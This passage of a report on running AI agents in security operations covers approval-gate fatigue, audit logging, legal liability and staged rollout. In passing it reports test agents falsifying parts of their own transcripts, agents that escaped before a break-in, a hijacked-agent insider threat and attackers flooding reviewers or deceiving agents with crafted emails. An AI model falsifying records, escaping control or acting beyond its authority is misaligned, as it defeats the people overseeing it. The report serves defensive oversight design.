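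Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated checker the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had less to lose than an analyst who might shut down an employer's server, so real analysts may well do better than 13.6%. But low stakes alone would not explain why the testers got worse as the requests accumulated. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

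In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they think harder about a whole plan than about a single command. They may also reject plans more often because plans involve more matters of taste.

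People who examine an agent's work can still miss its errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the visible tests. They found and fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 79% of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so an approver's confidence is a poor sign that the work is sound. Successful checks took 10.8 minutes on average, and unsuccessful ones took 5.8.

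Seeing an obvious failure helped participants resolve hidden faults only briefly, if at all. They resolved half of the hidden faults that came immediately after a task with such a failure, but only one in 11 when a correct task came in between. These groups were small, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Expertise seems to help. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) estimates that cadets at the US military academy followed incorrect AI advice 8.3% of the time on easy identification tasks, compared with 18.2% for the public. The cadets may have differed from the public in ways other than their training.

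*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a working university SOC. The researchers built an agent and tracked how analysts used its reports on 108 tickets. The analysts reused at least some of the agent's text in 91% of cases, but accepted its verdict in only 67% and its recommended action in 69%, so they weren't approving everything. They often had context the agent lacked, such as the fact that students commonly set up private network connections that look suspicious to security software.

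The analysts removed 34 of the agent's recommendations and never added a stronger one, but nobody independently checked their decisions, so these disagreements do not show that the analysts were right. All six had been selected for their experience, and three of them handled 100 of the tickets. They worked at their own pace on reports they had requested, whereas an analyst with a queue of approval requests during an attack would have less time to think.

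No study here measured how well analysts approve containment in those conditions. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that little research exists even on how confidence scores affect analysts' decisions when one kind of error does more harm than another. The evidence is strong enough to show that a gate alone does not make an action safe, but it does not give a failure rate that a SOC could use in its own calculations.

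### Too many requests

Suppose that a company's agents make 400 approval requests a day and each takes three minutes to check:

400 × 3 = 1,200 minutes = 20 hours

Reviewing 400 requests a day at three minutes each would take two and a half people working eight-hour days without a break. If the company assigned no extra staff, analysts might spend only 30 seconds on each request, for a total of 3 hours and 20 minutes. The records would still show 400 human approvals, but few would follow a careful review. Requests also tend to arrive together. If 60 came in during the first hour of an attack, reviewing them would occupy three people for the whole hour.

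People under this pressure often stop reviewing actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions proceed automatically. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that in five commercial agents, the only alternative to frequent requests was often an automated reviewer that users had little or no control over.

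More approval requests can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then becomes less reliable with each one. In the test, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent all 125 actions, compared with 42% when the reviewer was sent only the 64% that looked riskiest. Both figures are high because Turan chose difficult cases. The result also depends on the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, so a SOC cannot use it to decide how many requests are too many.

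An attacker could exploit this fatigue by causing a flood of harmless requests before the harmful one. In the same simulation, a system that sent 88% of harmless actions for review gave the attacker a 40% chance of success after 50 harmless actions. A system that sent 26% for review resisted the attack until there had been about 100 harmless actions. In a SOC, an attacker who can trigger alerts may be able to create such a flood.

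### Fewer gates and better evidence

Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, argues that a reviewer can read ten outputs a day closely but will approve whatever arrives when there are 100,000. It concludes that human review cannot be the only control. Slankamenac similarly wants people to focus on setting limits and approving decisions with serious consequences.

Approving narrow actions in advance, such as the capped laptop isolations in the table of levels, can reduce the number of requests. The list of permitted targets matters as much as the cap, since the agents in OpenSec often applied containment to the wrong targets. Ordinary software can also reject requests that break a fixed rule, so nobody has to read them.

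Suppose such measures deal with 300 of the company's 400 daily requests, and the other 100 belong to 40 incidents. An analyst could review each incident's actions together. At ten minutes per incident, this would take less than seven hours, and each decision would get over three times as long as before. The analyst would also see how the actions fit together, and so might notice the problem with disabling a second administrator account.

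An approval request should give the approver the information needed to reject it. For the trading server, it might show the exact action, the original log entries, any evidence that there was no attack, the services that depend on the server and how to reverse the isolation. In the university SOC, Banstola and colleagues found that analysts barely used the agent until it attached screenshots from the original security tools. They submitted three tickets in the first four weeks and 105 in the following two months. A screenshot lets an analyst confirm a fact without repeating the search, though it cannot show what the agent failed to look for.

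Some practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* gave up reviewing what their agents showed them because they were tired, rushed or overwhelmed. A short summary with links to the evidence would probably serve them better than a full transcript. The software should also tie each approval to one exact action and cancel it if the details change, because *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research showing that an agent can carry out a different action from the one a person approved.

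For the most serious decisions, the approver can form an opinion before seeing the agent's. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend this in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* because people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. An analyst would look at the evidence about the trading server, write down a verdict and only then open the agent's recommendation. This takes longer, so it would suit a handful of decisions a day but not hundreds.

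The company should also test its approvers. A second person can recheck a sample of approvals, and the SOC can plant requests that a careful approver ought to refuse, using software to block the planted actions from running. If an approver allows five of 20 planted requests, the company can roughly estimate that the gate stops three-quarters of wrong actions and use that figure in the threshold calculation. Telling approvers what they missed may help them improve. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 28% of hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results, though practice could also explain the gain. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers may be tempted to use the results to judge performance.

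### Cover for approvers

Someone must be available to approve actions whenever the agent may request them. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. A rota should name an approver and a deputy for each shift. The deputy needs the same access as the approver and enough knowledge of the system to recognise and refuse a bad request.

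The company should also decide in advance what the system should do if nobody answers. After ten minutes, it might isolate a laptop anyway, because a mistake would do little harm. For the trading server, it might call the deputy and block only the suspicious outside address in the meantime. A small company that cannot staff a night shift could pay an outside security firm to provide approvers, or rely more on narrow actions approved in advance.

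Long shifts undermine the approval gate, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and rotation between tasks. They also recommend that approvers not be people who benefit from a quick approval. For instance, an engineer under pressure to release a patch should not approve it.

Approvers need real authority to say no. SecureWorld's *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams* reports a survey in which 50% of organisations held the human decision-maker accountable when an AI mistake caused a security failure. It argues that analysts who carry this risk must have the training and time to challenge the AI. If managers judge analysts mainly by how fast they clear the queue, analysts have a strong reason not to challenge it.

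### Loss of skill

Even a well-rested approver needs to know how to do the work. Junior analysts have traditionally learned by sorting many routine, mostly harmless alerts until they could recognise the unusual ones. If an agent handles those alerts, the juniors lose that practice, and in a few years the SOC may have too few people who can tell when the agent is wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI weakens the skills that oversight requires. The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that automation gives operators less practice, even though they must still take over when something goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues rely on argument and research from other fields, so their paper does not show how quickly SOC analysts lose their skills. An agent could also help junior analysts learn by showing them how it investigated a case, provided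 they have time to study its work and know enough to question it.

The researchers in the university SOC wanted to reduce the risk that users would miss the agent's errors, so they offered it only to analysts whom managers considered more experienced. All of these analysts had worked there for at least six months. The precaution is sensible, but it works only while new analysts can still gain that experience without the agent.

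A SOC can preserve some of this training by setting aside alerts for people to investigate unaided. For example, a junior analyst could spend an hour a day on six alerts before seeing the agent's verdicts, then discuss any differences with a senior colleague. This reduces the time the agent saves, but it gives the junior analyst regular practice and the SOC independent verdicts to check the agent against. Senior analysts need similar practice with whole incidents, including some in which the agent is unavailable.

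## Records, responsibility and legal duties

When an agent makes a serious mistake, even one that a person approved, the organisation has to find out what happened, repair the damage and work out who must pay for it. It needs good records to do any of this.

### What a record must contain

Suppose an agent isolates a healthy trading server at 2:14 a.m. and customers cannot trade for an hour. To reconstruct the decision, an investigator would need:

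| Item | In this case |
|---|---|
| Agent identity | Which agent acted, who owns it and what started the task |
| Versions | The exact model, instruction file and tools in use that night |
| Input | The alert and instructions as the model received them |
| Tool calls | Every query and command, with its time and result |
| Evidence | The original log entries behind the verdict |
| Test results | Whether a second source confirmed the infection |
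| Action | What the agent changed, and the server's settings beforehand |
| Approver | Who approved the isolation and what the request showed them, or which rule allowed it without approval |

The record should include copies of the original log entries the agent read, because a link to them stops working once the SIEM deletes its old logs. Without those entries, nobody can tell whether the agent misread genuine evidence or read entries that an attacker had planted. Passwords should be removed before the record is saved, which software can do.

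If several agents work on the same case, each should attach the same case number to its entries. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a unified audit log for exchanges between agents, and a record of each permission that one agent passes to another.

### Protecting the log from the agent

If an agent can edit its own log, the agent or an attacker who takes it over can hide what the agent did. ASD's ACSC and its partners therefore recommend running agents where they have no write access to logs. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) sets out ten principles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they include keeping a tamper-evident record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot alter.

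Software outside the agent can write each entry as a command passes through it, so the agent has no chance to leave anything out. To make later changes visible, the software can give each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry's text and the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint of entry 40 = hash(text of entry 40 + fingerprint of entry 39)

If each log entry's fingerprint is calculated from its text and the previous entry's fingerprint, changing one word of an entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. An intruder who controlled the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a system with different administrators.

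Fingerprints show whether anyone has changed a log entry, but not whether the entry was true when it was written. OpenAI's test agents falsified parts of some of their own transcripts, so a log should separate what an agent wrote about its work from what other software recorded it doing.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

If someone asks an agent why it isolated a server, the model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text. The explanation may be plausible without describing what led to the action. For example, the agent might cite a suspicious sign-in even though it would have isolated the server without one. ASD's ACSC and its partners point out that even an agent with access to evidence may rely on what its model learned in training, often without making this clear.

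An investigator can test whether a sign-in led an agent to isolate a server by replaying the case in a sandbox with the sign-in removed. One replay is not enough, because an agent's behaviour varies. If the agent isolates the server in 18 of 20 runs with the sign-in and 17 of 20 without it, the sign-in probably made little difference. If it isolates the server in only 2 of 20 runs without the sign-in, the sign-in mattered a great deal. The test requires the saved input and the same model version, which the provider may have withdrawn.

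Explanations are still useful as leads. A mismatch between an agent's stated plan and its actions is also a warning sign, and the agencies recommend software that looks for such mismatches.

### Finding what matters in a long log

If a SOC receives 4,500 alerts a day and an agent takes 40 steps on each, the SOC would record 180,000 steps a day. Reading them at one second per step would take 50 hours.

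A short summary of each decision, linked to the full log, makes the log easier to search. Reviewers can start with deletions, refused requests, permission changes and messages to other agents. A language model can write the summaries, but the company should keep the original log entries.

### Watching agents as possible insiders

Anthropic sends every automated approval, tool call and message between agents to its SIEM, according to Clinton. Its security team treats agents as a new type of insider threat and raises alerts when they misbehave. The comparison is useful because a hijacked agent, like a dishonest employee, already has legitimate access. A SIEM rule might flag an agent that reads a system it has never used before or starts sending far more data than usual.

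Such rules work less well for an agent whose normal work varies, such as one that investigates incidents. Letting the SOC's triage agent handle alerts about itself also creates a conflict of interest, so those alerts should go straight to a person.

Anthropic also logs the reasoning behind each automatic code approval, and people review a risk-weighted sample. Clinton does not give the sample's size or the number of errors it finds. Suppose, hypothetically, that agents approve 1,000 changes a month, 50 of them to sensitive code, and engineers have time to check 60. A simple random sample would include about three of the sensitive changes, while a risk-weighted sample might include 40 sensitive changes and 20 others.

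If the engineers found four bad approvals among the 40 and none among the 20, the raw error rate would be 4/60, or 6.7%. That would be misleading, because the sample contains far more sensitive changes than the month's work did. Weighting each group by its true size gives:

(50 × 4/40 + 950 × 0/20) / 1,000 = 0.5%

However, finding no errors in the 20 ordinary changes checked is consistent with an error rate as high as 14% among all ordinary changes, or about 130 bad approvals. A malicious change that looked ordinary would also have only a 2% chance of being sampled. Sampling therefore works well for finding repeated errors in risky code but poorly for catching a single attack.

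### When the model changes

After Anthropic upgraded the model behind its incident-response agent, the agent began asking another agent for help, even though its permissions had not changed. A company should therefore treat a new model version as a change to the whole agent, and record when the new version took effect so that investigators can compare incidents before and after.

Before switching versions of the agent, the company can run both on the same past cases and compare which ones each gets wrong, since two versions with the same total accuracy can make different mistakes. Suppose each judges 190 of 200 cases correctly. Little has changed if they fail on the same ten, but if their failures are all different, the new version gets ten cases wrong that the SOC had learned to trust the agent with.

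The comparison should also cover which tools each version used and whom it contacted. Checking only the verdicts would have missed the new behaviour of Anthropic's agent. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend being able to roll back to an earlier version, but a company that rents its model can do this only while the provider still offers that version.

### Stopping an agent that misbehaves

The SOC first suspends the agent, its queued tasks and any other agents it has started. Someone must take over its work, since an attack may still be under way. The SOC then revokes the agent's credentials, because an attacker who copied them could keep using them after the agent has stopped.

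Next, the SOC preserves the evidence. Staff should copy the agent's temporary environment before it disappears. If the contract forbids the AI provider from keeping customer data, the company's copy of the exchange with the model may be the only one.

Staff should undo the agent's actions only after this, and should check each one first. If the agent isolated five laptops and one was infected, reconnecting all five would put the intruder back on the network. Staff may have to reconnect an essential server before they finish collecting evidence, but they can save a copy of its state first.

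ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend practising the response to a compromised agent and using software that automatically restricts an agent when it behaves unexpectedly. An attacker might provoke such behaviour to switch off the company's defences. Reducing the agent to read-only access is a reasonable compromise, because the agent can keep investigating while a person decides whether to stop it completely.

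### Who answers for an error

Customers who lose money because of the isolated trading server will usually seek compensation first from the company that runs it. The company chose the agent and gave it access, so it cannot pass the blame to software. When Air Canada's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. The case was a small claim about bad advice and does not bind courts elsewhere, but the reasoning would apply at least as well to an agent that a company had allowed to shut down a server.

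Each agent should have a named owner inside the company. Czarniak proposes tying every agent's identity to a human controller, and ASD's ACSC and its partners want policies that define legal accountability and who owns the risk. The owner might remove old permissions and answer for the agent's settings. Being named in a register does not usually make the owner personally liable to customers, because employers are generally liable for their employees' mistakes at work.

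The approver is responsible only for whether the approval was reasonable given what the request showed. If the request left out the fact that customers depended on the server, the person who designed the request bears more of the blame, but the approver bears more if the request included that fact and they approved it in three seconds.

How much the company can recover from its suppliers depends largely on its contracts. Business software contracts often cap the supplier's liability, for example at a year's fees. If the outage cost $500,000 and the cap was $60,000, the company would normally bear the other $440,000, even if the security vendor were entirely at fault. The vendor may also rent its model from an AI company that has no contract with the customer. Before signing, a customer can ask for a higher cap on damage the agent causes, advance notice of model changes, and access to the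 supplier's records after an incident.

Product liability law may not cover a company's losses. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and covers products sold after 9 December 2026. But it compensates individuals for harms such as injury and damage to private property, so a company could not use it to recover lost trading income. There is little case law on how to divide such a loss between the company, the vendor and the model provider.

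### Harm that a company could foresee

Liability often depends on whether a company should have foreseen the harm. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The attorney general's office alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

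OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That response may help show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but it could also support the claim that the danger was foreseeable. No court has ruled on the allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The case also concerns a developer's tests, so a ruling might not apply to a company that uses a defensive agent.

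A company's logs can make an agent's later mistakes foreseeable. If they show that the agent isolated the wrong server twice in March, the company will struggle to argue that nobody could have predicted a third mistake in April. The company should therefore make sure that somebody reads the warnings and records what they did about them. Keeping fewer logs would be a bad solution, because the company would also lose its evidence that it had acted carefully.

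### Security agents under the EU AI Act

The heaviest duties in the EU AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that the provider, usually the developer, must manage the system's risks, document it, declare that it meets the rules and register it. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, have lighter duties, such as assigning competent people to oversee it.

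Most defensive agents probably fall outside the high-risk class. One high-risk category covers safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), this category excludes systems used solely for cybersecurity, because a safety component must directly protect people or property from physical harm. The Commission's examples of exempt systems include one that helps detect unauthorised access and another that identifies suspicious email addresses and stolen data.

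McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* notes that the draft exempts cybersecurity monitoring of an energy grid's networks but treats a system as high-risk if it looks for anomalies to monitor the grid's stability or shutdown procedures. Because of the word "solely", an agent that did both jobs could be high-risk if its operator was an officially designated critical entity. Dividing the work between two agents might not avoid this. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, an article on a site that publishes law firms' commentary, explains that the draft assesses linked agents as one system if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. Adding a human approver does not change the classification either.

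The employment category of the high-risk list is more likely to affect a SOC. It includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, and the exemption for critical infrastructure does not settle how it applies to security tools. An agent that checks logins for signs of a stolen password is not meant to evaluate anyone's work. An agent comes much closer to this category if it ranks employees by how likely they are to steal data and sends the ranking to their managers, or if it scores analysts on how well they review approval requests. A company that builds an agent for a high-risk purpose can become its provider and take on the heavier duties of that role.

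These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for both categories. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed it from 2 August 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already in use by the new date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that replaced an agent's model in 2028 would have to consider whether that counted as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nothing changes, according to McCann FitzGerald.

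Some duties already apply to agents that are not high-risk. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that organisations must take measures to support staff AI literacy, which could include training for approvers. People must also be told when they are dealing with an AI system, so an agent that messages an employee about a strange sign-in should identify itself as AI.

The classification could still change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

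### Reading employees' data

A defensive agent that is outside the high-risk class may still be subject to privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a lawful reason for using personal data and limits the use to what is necessary. It recognises network security as a legitimate reason, but only for processing that is strictly necessary and proportionate. Checking one mailbox after a phishing alert is easier to justify than letting an agent read every mailbox without a specific alert. National employment laws may add further conditions, such as consulting staff representatives.

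Czarniak proposes filtering out personal data before it reaches an agent. This suits code scanning, but an agent has to read someone's email to investigate phishing.

Audit records make the problem harder, since a complete record of that investigation includes the employee's messages. The company can restrict who may open the messages and delete them sooner than the short record of the decision. If an agent leaks personal data, the company generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of it to notify the regulator under the GDPR, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

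### Reporting exploited flaws

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers of "products with digital elements", meaning connected devices and software sold in the EU, to report severe security incidents and any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, this duty has applied since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the flaw or incident, and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for an exploited flaw, or within a month for a severe incident.

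Most findings from a scanning agent do not trigger this duty. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that a flaw triggers it only when the manufacturer has reliable evidence that someone has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. A proof of exploit that an agent runs in the company's own sandbox would not count. But an attacker who took over the channel through which a manufacturer releases security updates would cause a severe incident, which is another reason to keep agents away from the release system.

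Incident-response agents may affect when the deadline for an early warning starts to run. Mondaq reports that a manufacturer becomes aware once it is reasonably certain, after a prompt initial assessment, that exploitation or a severe incident has occurred. Suppose an agent finds convincing evidence at 2:10 a.m. on Saturday that attackers are exploiting a manufacturer's product, but nobody reads its report until 9 a.m. on Monday. If the agent's assessment counts, the early warning was due at 2:10 a.m. on Sunday. The manufacturer could argue that it was not aware until a person confirmed the finding, but it would be safer to have the agent call someone immediately.

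That person will also have to file the report. Markovic (2026) reports in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the EU cybersecurity agency's platform has no interface for automatic submissions, so manufacturers must use a web form. An agent can still prepare the details from its records.

### Scanning other people's systems

A company may examine its own code freely, but it needs permission to test someone else's live system. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act make unauthorised access to a computer a crime, and a defensive purpose does not by itself make access lawful. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this policy does not bind state prosecutors or prevent the system's owner from suing.

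An agent can exceed its authorisation without anyone intending it to. Suppose it finds a flaw in a component that the company buys from a supplier, then tries the attack on the supplier's public server to see whether it works there. The company's authority to scan its own copy does not extend to that server. A network rule should therefore block every address outside the written authorisation. If the agent reaches an outside system anyway, its log will help the company tell the owner exactly what the agent touched.

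### Voluntary standards

NIST's ten principles for agent identity are advisory. Under them, each agent is separate from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. What an agent may do is also kept separate from what it decides to try. Biometric Update reports that current technology does not yet fully meet all ten principles, and that NIST plans demonstrations and a practical guide. Following a September 2026 executive order, NIST's recent documents on the project use "super intelligence" instead of "AI", which may confuse readers who search for the older term.

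NIST also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* expects it to produce voluntary guidelines, so the article overstates the change when it describes the launch as the moment agent risk became a compliance obligation. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI.

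OWASP, a non-profit group known for its lists of common software risks, has published a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. The list includes the hijacking of an agent's goals, misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privileges, and rogue agents. A SOC can use it to check its threat model for missing risks, but the list does not show how likely each risk is there.

| Rule or document | Status in December 2026 | Whom it concerns |
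|---|---|---|
| AI Act, staff literacy | Binding | Organisations that provide or use AI |
| AI Act, high-risk duties for infrastructure and employment | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Providers and deployers of the listed systems |
| European Commission's guidelines on high-risk AI | Advice, published in draft | Providers, deployers and regulators |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Binding since 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers selling in the EU |
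| GDPR | Binding | Organisations handling personal data within its scope |
| US and UK computer misuse laws | Binding | Anyone accessing a computer within their scope |
| NIST's principles and draft profile | Advice | Any organisation |
| OWASP's agentic list | Advice | Any organisation |
| Guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners | Advice | Any organisation |

Voluntary guidance can still have legal effects. A customer can make NIST's principles binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract. After an incident, a court might treat widely accepted guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done, so a company that departs from it should record why.

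## Introducing agents in stages and widening their authority

No organisation knows in advance how often an agent will make mistakes on its network, so most guidance recommends widening an agent's authority gradually. ASD's ACSC and its partners call this progressive deployment. The agent starts with little access, and the organisation adds or withdraws access based on continuous evaluation. The agencies leave each organisation to set the criteria for each change.

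### A sequence with tests

Brockman sets out stages for introducing an agent to alert triage. The agent first either reviews alerts that staff have already resolved, using read-only access to existing logs, or scans a single repository. It summarises the evidence and suggests a verdict, but a person makes every decision. As confidence in the agent grows, it comments on pull requests, then triages live alerts, and finally closes narrowly defined false positives by itself.

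Brockman does not specify how much confidence each step requires, and his order stops short of containment. A fuller sequence, with shadow mode added, might look like this:

| Stage | Needed before it starts | What to measure | Test for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases, read-only | Resolved cases with the verdicts hidden, and the staff's own error rates | Missed threats, false alarms | The agent misses no more known attacks than analysts did |
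| Shadow mode | A live feed that the agent can read but not change | Missed threats (including planted ones), wrong proposals, staff hours spent comparing | The agent meets its targets for several weeks |
| Advice on live work | Analysts with time to check the advice | Missed threats, time to a verified fix, staff hours per case | Analysts work faster and miss no more than before |
| Narrow, reversible actions | A tested way to undo each action, a cap, and someone on call | Wrong actions, reversals, time taken to reverse | Few reversals over a period that includes a busy spell |
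| Wider authority | A separate decision for each new kind of action | All of the above | None, because checks continue |

The company should set the numerical targets before the trial begins, because staff who have spent three months on an agent may otherwise accept whatever score it gets.

The company also needs figures from before it introduced the agent. In a survey of 93 senior security leaders in SimSpace's *The State of Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026), about 20% could not consistently measure how quickly their teams detected and responded to attacks. Such a team cannot tell whether an agent has made it faster.

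### Past cases and shadow mode

Replaying old cases is safe and takes little effort, but the results can overstate the agent's ability. If the agent can open the old tickets, it may find the analyst's verdict and repeat it. The archive also contains only attacks that somebody noticed, so a perfect score shows that the agent can match the staff but not that it would catch attacks they missed.

In shadow mode, the agent reads live alerts alongside the analysts and records what it would do, such as isolating a laptop, but takes no action. The analysts should reach their own verdicts without seeing the agent's, and a senior colleague should settle the disagreements. If the agent and the analysts disagree on 5% of 500 daily alerts, settling those 25 cases at ten minutes each takes about four hours a day.

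At Anthropic, by contrast, Clinton says a new review agent's comments go to a person for approval "until trust is earned". That person sees the agent's opinion before forming their own, so a high approval rate may partly reflect deference. The planted malicious changes are a better test because the security team knows the right answer, although a real attacker might write subtler changes than a colleague would.

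Anthropic has also widened an agent's authority in this way. Claude first assessed the security risks of project designs for the security team. Once the security team was confident in these assessments, it let other teams approve their own projects if Claude rated the risk low enough. This saves specialists' time, but Claude's rating now helps decide whether a specialist reviews a project at all. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise against leaving that decision to an agent. Having people recheck some of the projects rated low-risk would reduce the danger of relying on Claude's rating.

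Shadow mode cannot show what an action would have done. If the agent proposes isolating a server and nobody does it, the SOC doesn't learn that the payroll system depends on that server. The SOC can discover some of these effects by carrying out the proposals on a test copy.

### From advice to narrow actions

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence for analysts. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* adds that the lowest-risk tasks often involve advising a person instead of changing a system. To test whether the advice helps, the SOC could withhold it from a random fifth of cases and compare them with the rest on time taken and mistakes found later.

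The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) recommends limiting autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". To judge whether an action qualifies, a company can use the NCSC's five criteria: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Blocking one outside address on one laptop does well on all five. A new company-wide firewall rule is just as easy to remove, but its reach is much wider and its effects are harder to predict.

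Staff can easily misjudge how predictable an action's effects are. An agent might close a network route that nobody has used for a month and lock out a client who connects once a quarter. Chismon wants more research into proving that actions assumed to be low-risk really are, for example by using AI to show from traffic logs that a company knows every route its clients use.

Priyesh Bansal, a product leader at Cerebras Systems, similarly told SC Media (2026) that an agent may correctly identify something unusual but lack the business context to predict what its repair will disrupt. Even a sound repair often has to wait while engineers work out what depends on the system.

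Closing an alert as a false positive, the last step in Brockman's order, is less reversible than it seems because, although anyone can reopen the alert, nobody has a reason to look at it again. Analysts should therefore recheck a random sample of closed alerts. If they recheck 20 a day and one closed alert in 10,000 hides a real attack, they would find a missed attack about once every 500 days, so the SOC should also plant test attacks.

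### Why the number of findings misleads

Supporters of a scanning agent may point to how many flaws it has reported. Suppose one agent reports 500 suspected flaws a month, of which 50 are real, and another reports 80, of which 45 are real. Engineers have 100 hours a month to check reports, which takes half an hour each, and repair real flaws, which takes two hours each.

First agent: 10 reports checked per real flaw, so 5 + 2 = 7 hours per fix, or about 14 fixes

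Second agent: 1.8 reports checked per real flaw, so 0.9 + 2 = 2.9 hours per fix, or about 35 fixes

The first agent reports six times as many flaws but leads to fewer than half as many repairs. Brockman likewise calls producing more findings for people to validate an "anti-goal". The number of findings can also fall because the code has improved.

Time to a verified fix is a better measure. It runs from when the agent reports the flaw to when the original attack fails against the released version. The company should include flaws that are still open, or a team that repairs only the easy ones will look fast. The count of staff hours should include time spent checking the agent's work, undoing its mistakes and maintaining its instructions.

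### What a clean trial proves

Suppose an agent takes 300 actions in a trial and all of them are correct. If its true error rate were 1%, it would have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent actions without an error:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The company can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the trial cannot show that. At 1,000 actions a day, a 1% error rate would mean about 10 errors every day.

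| Correct actions in a row | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors this still permits at 1,000 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 1 every 10 days |

Whether 10 errors a day matter depends on the action. A company might tolerate 10 needless five-minute blocks on outside addresses, but not 10 deleted mailboxes.

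One error in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. A company that restarts the trial after each failure until it gets a clean run learns much less, because an agent with a 1% error rate would have about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such trials.

The calculation also assumes that the actions are independent. If the 300 actions came from only 10 incidents, and the agent tended to get each incident entirely right or entirely wrong, the trial would be closer to 10 tests than 300, and the upper bound would be about 26%. The actions must also be representative of the agent's future work. A trial run in a quiet month doesn't show how the agent would perform during a major attack.

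Attackers weaken the inference most, because they choose what the agent sees. Suppose one in 200 emails written to deceive the agent succeeds. A trial on 300 ordinary alerts may include no such emails, but an attacker who sends 500 would have a 92% chance of deceiving the agent at least once. The attacker can then reuse the wording that worked.

A trial can miss rare cases that the agent gets wrong. If one alert in 5,000 involves an unusual old server and the agent always misjudges those alerts, a trial of 300 alerts has only about a 6% chance of including one. At 1,000 alerts a day, the agent would receive one about every five days. The company can add rare cases to the trial, but it should count them separately because they would distort the overall error rate.

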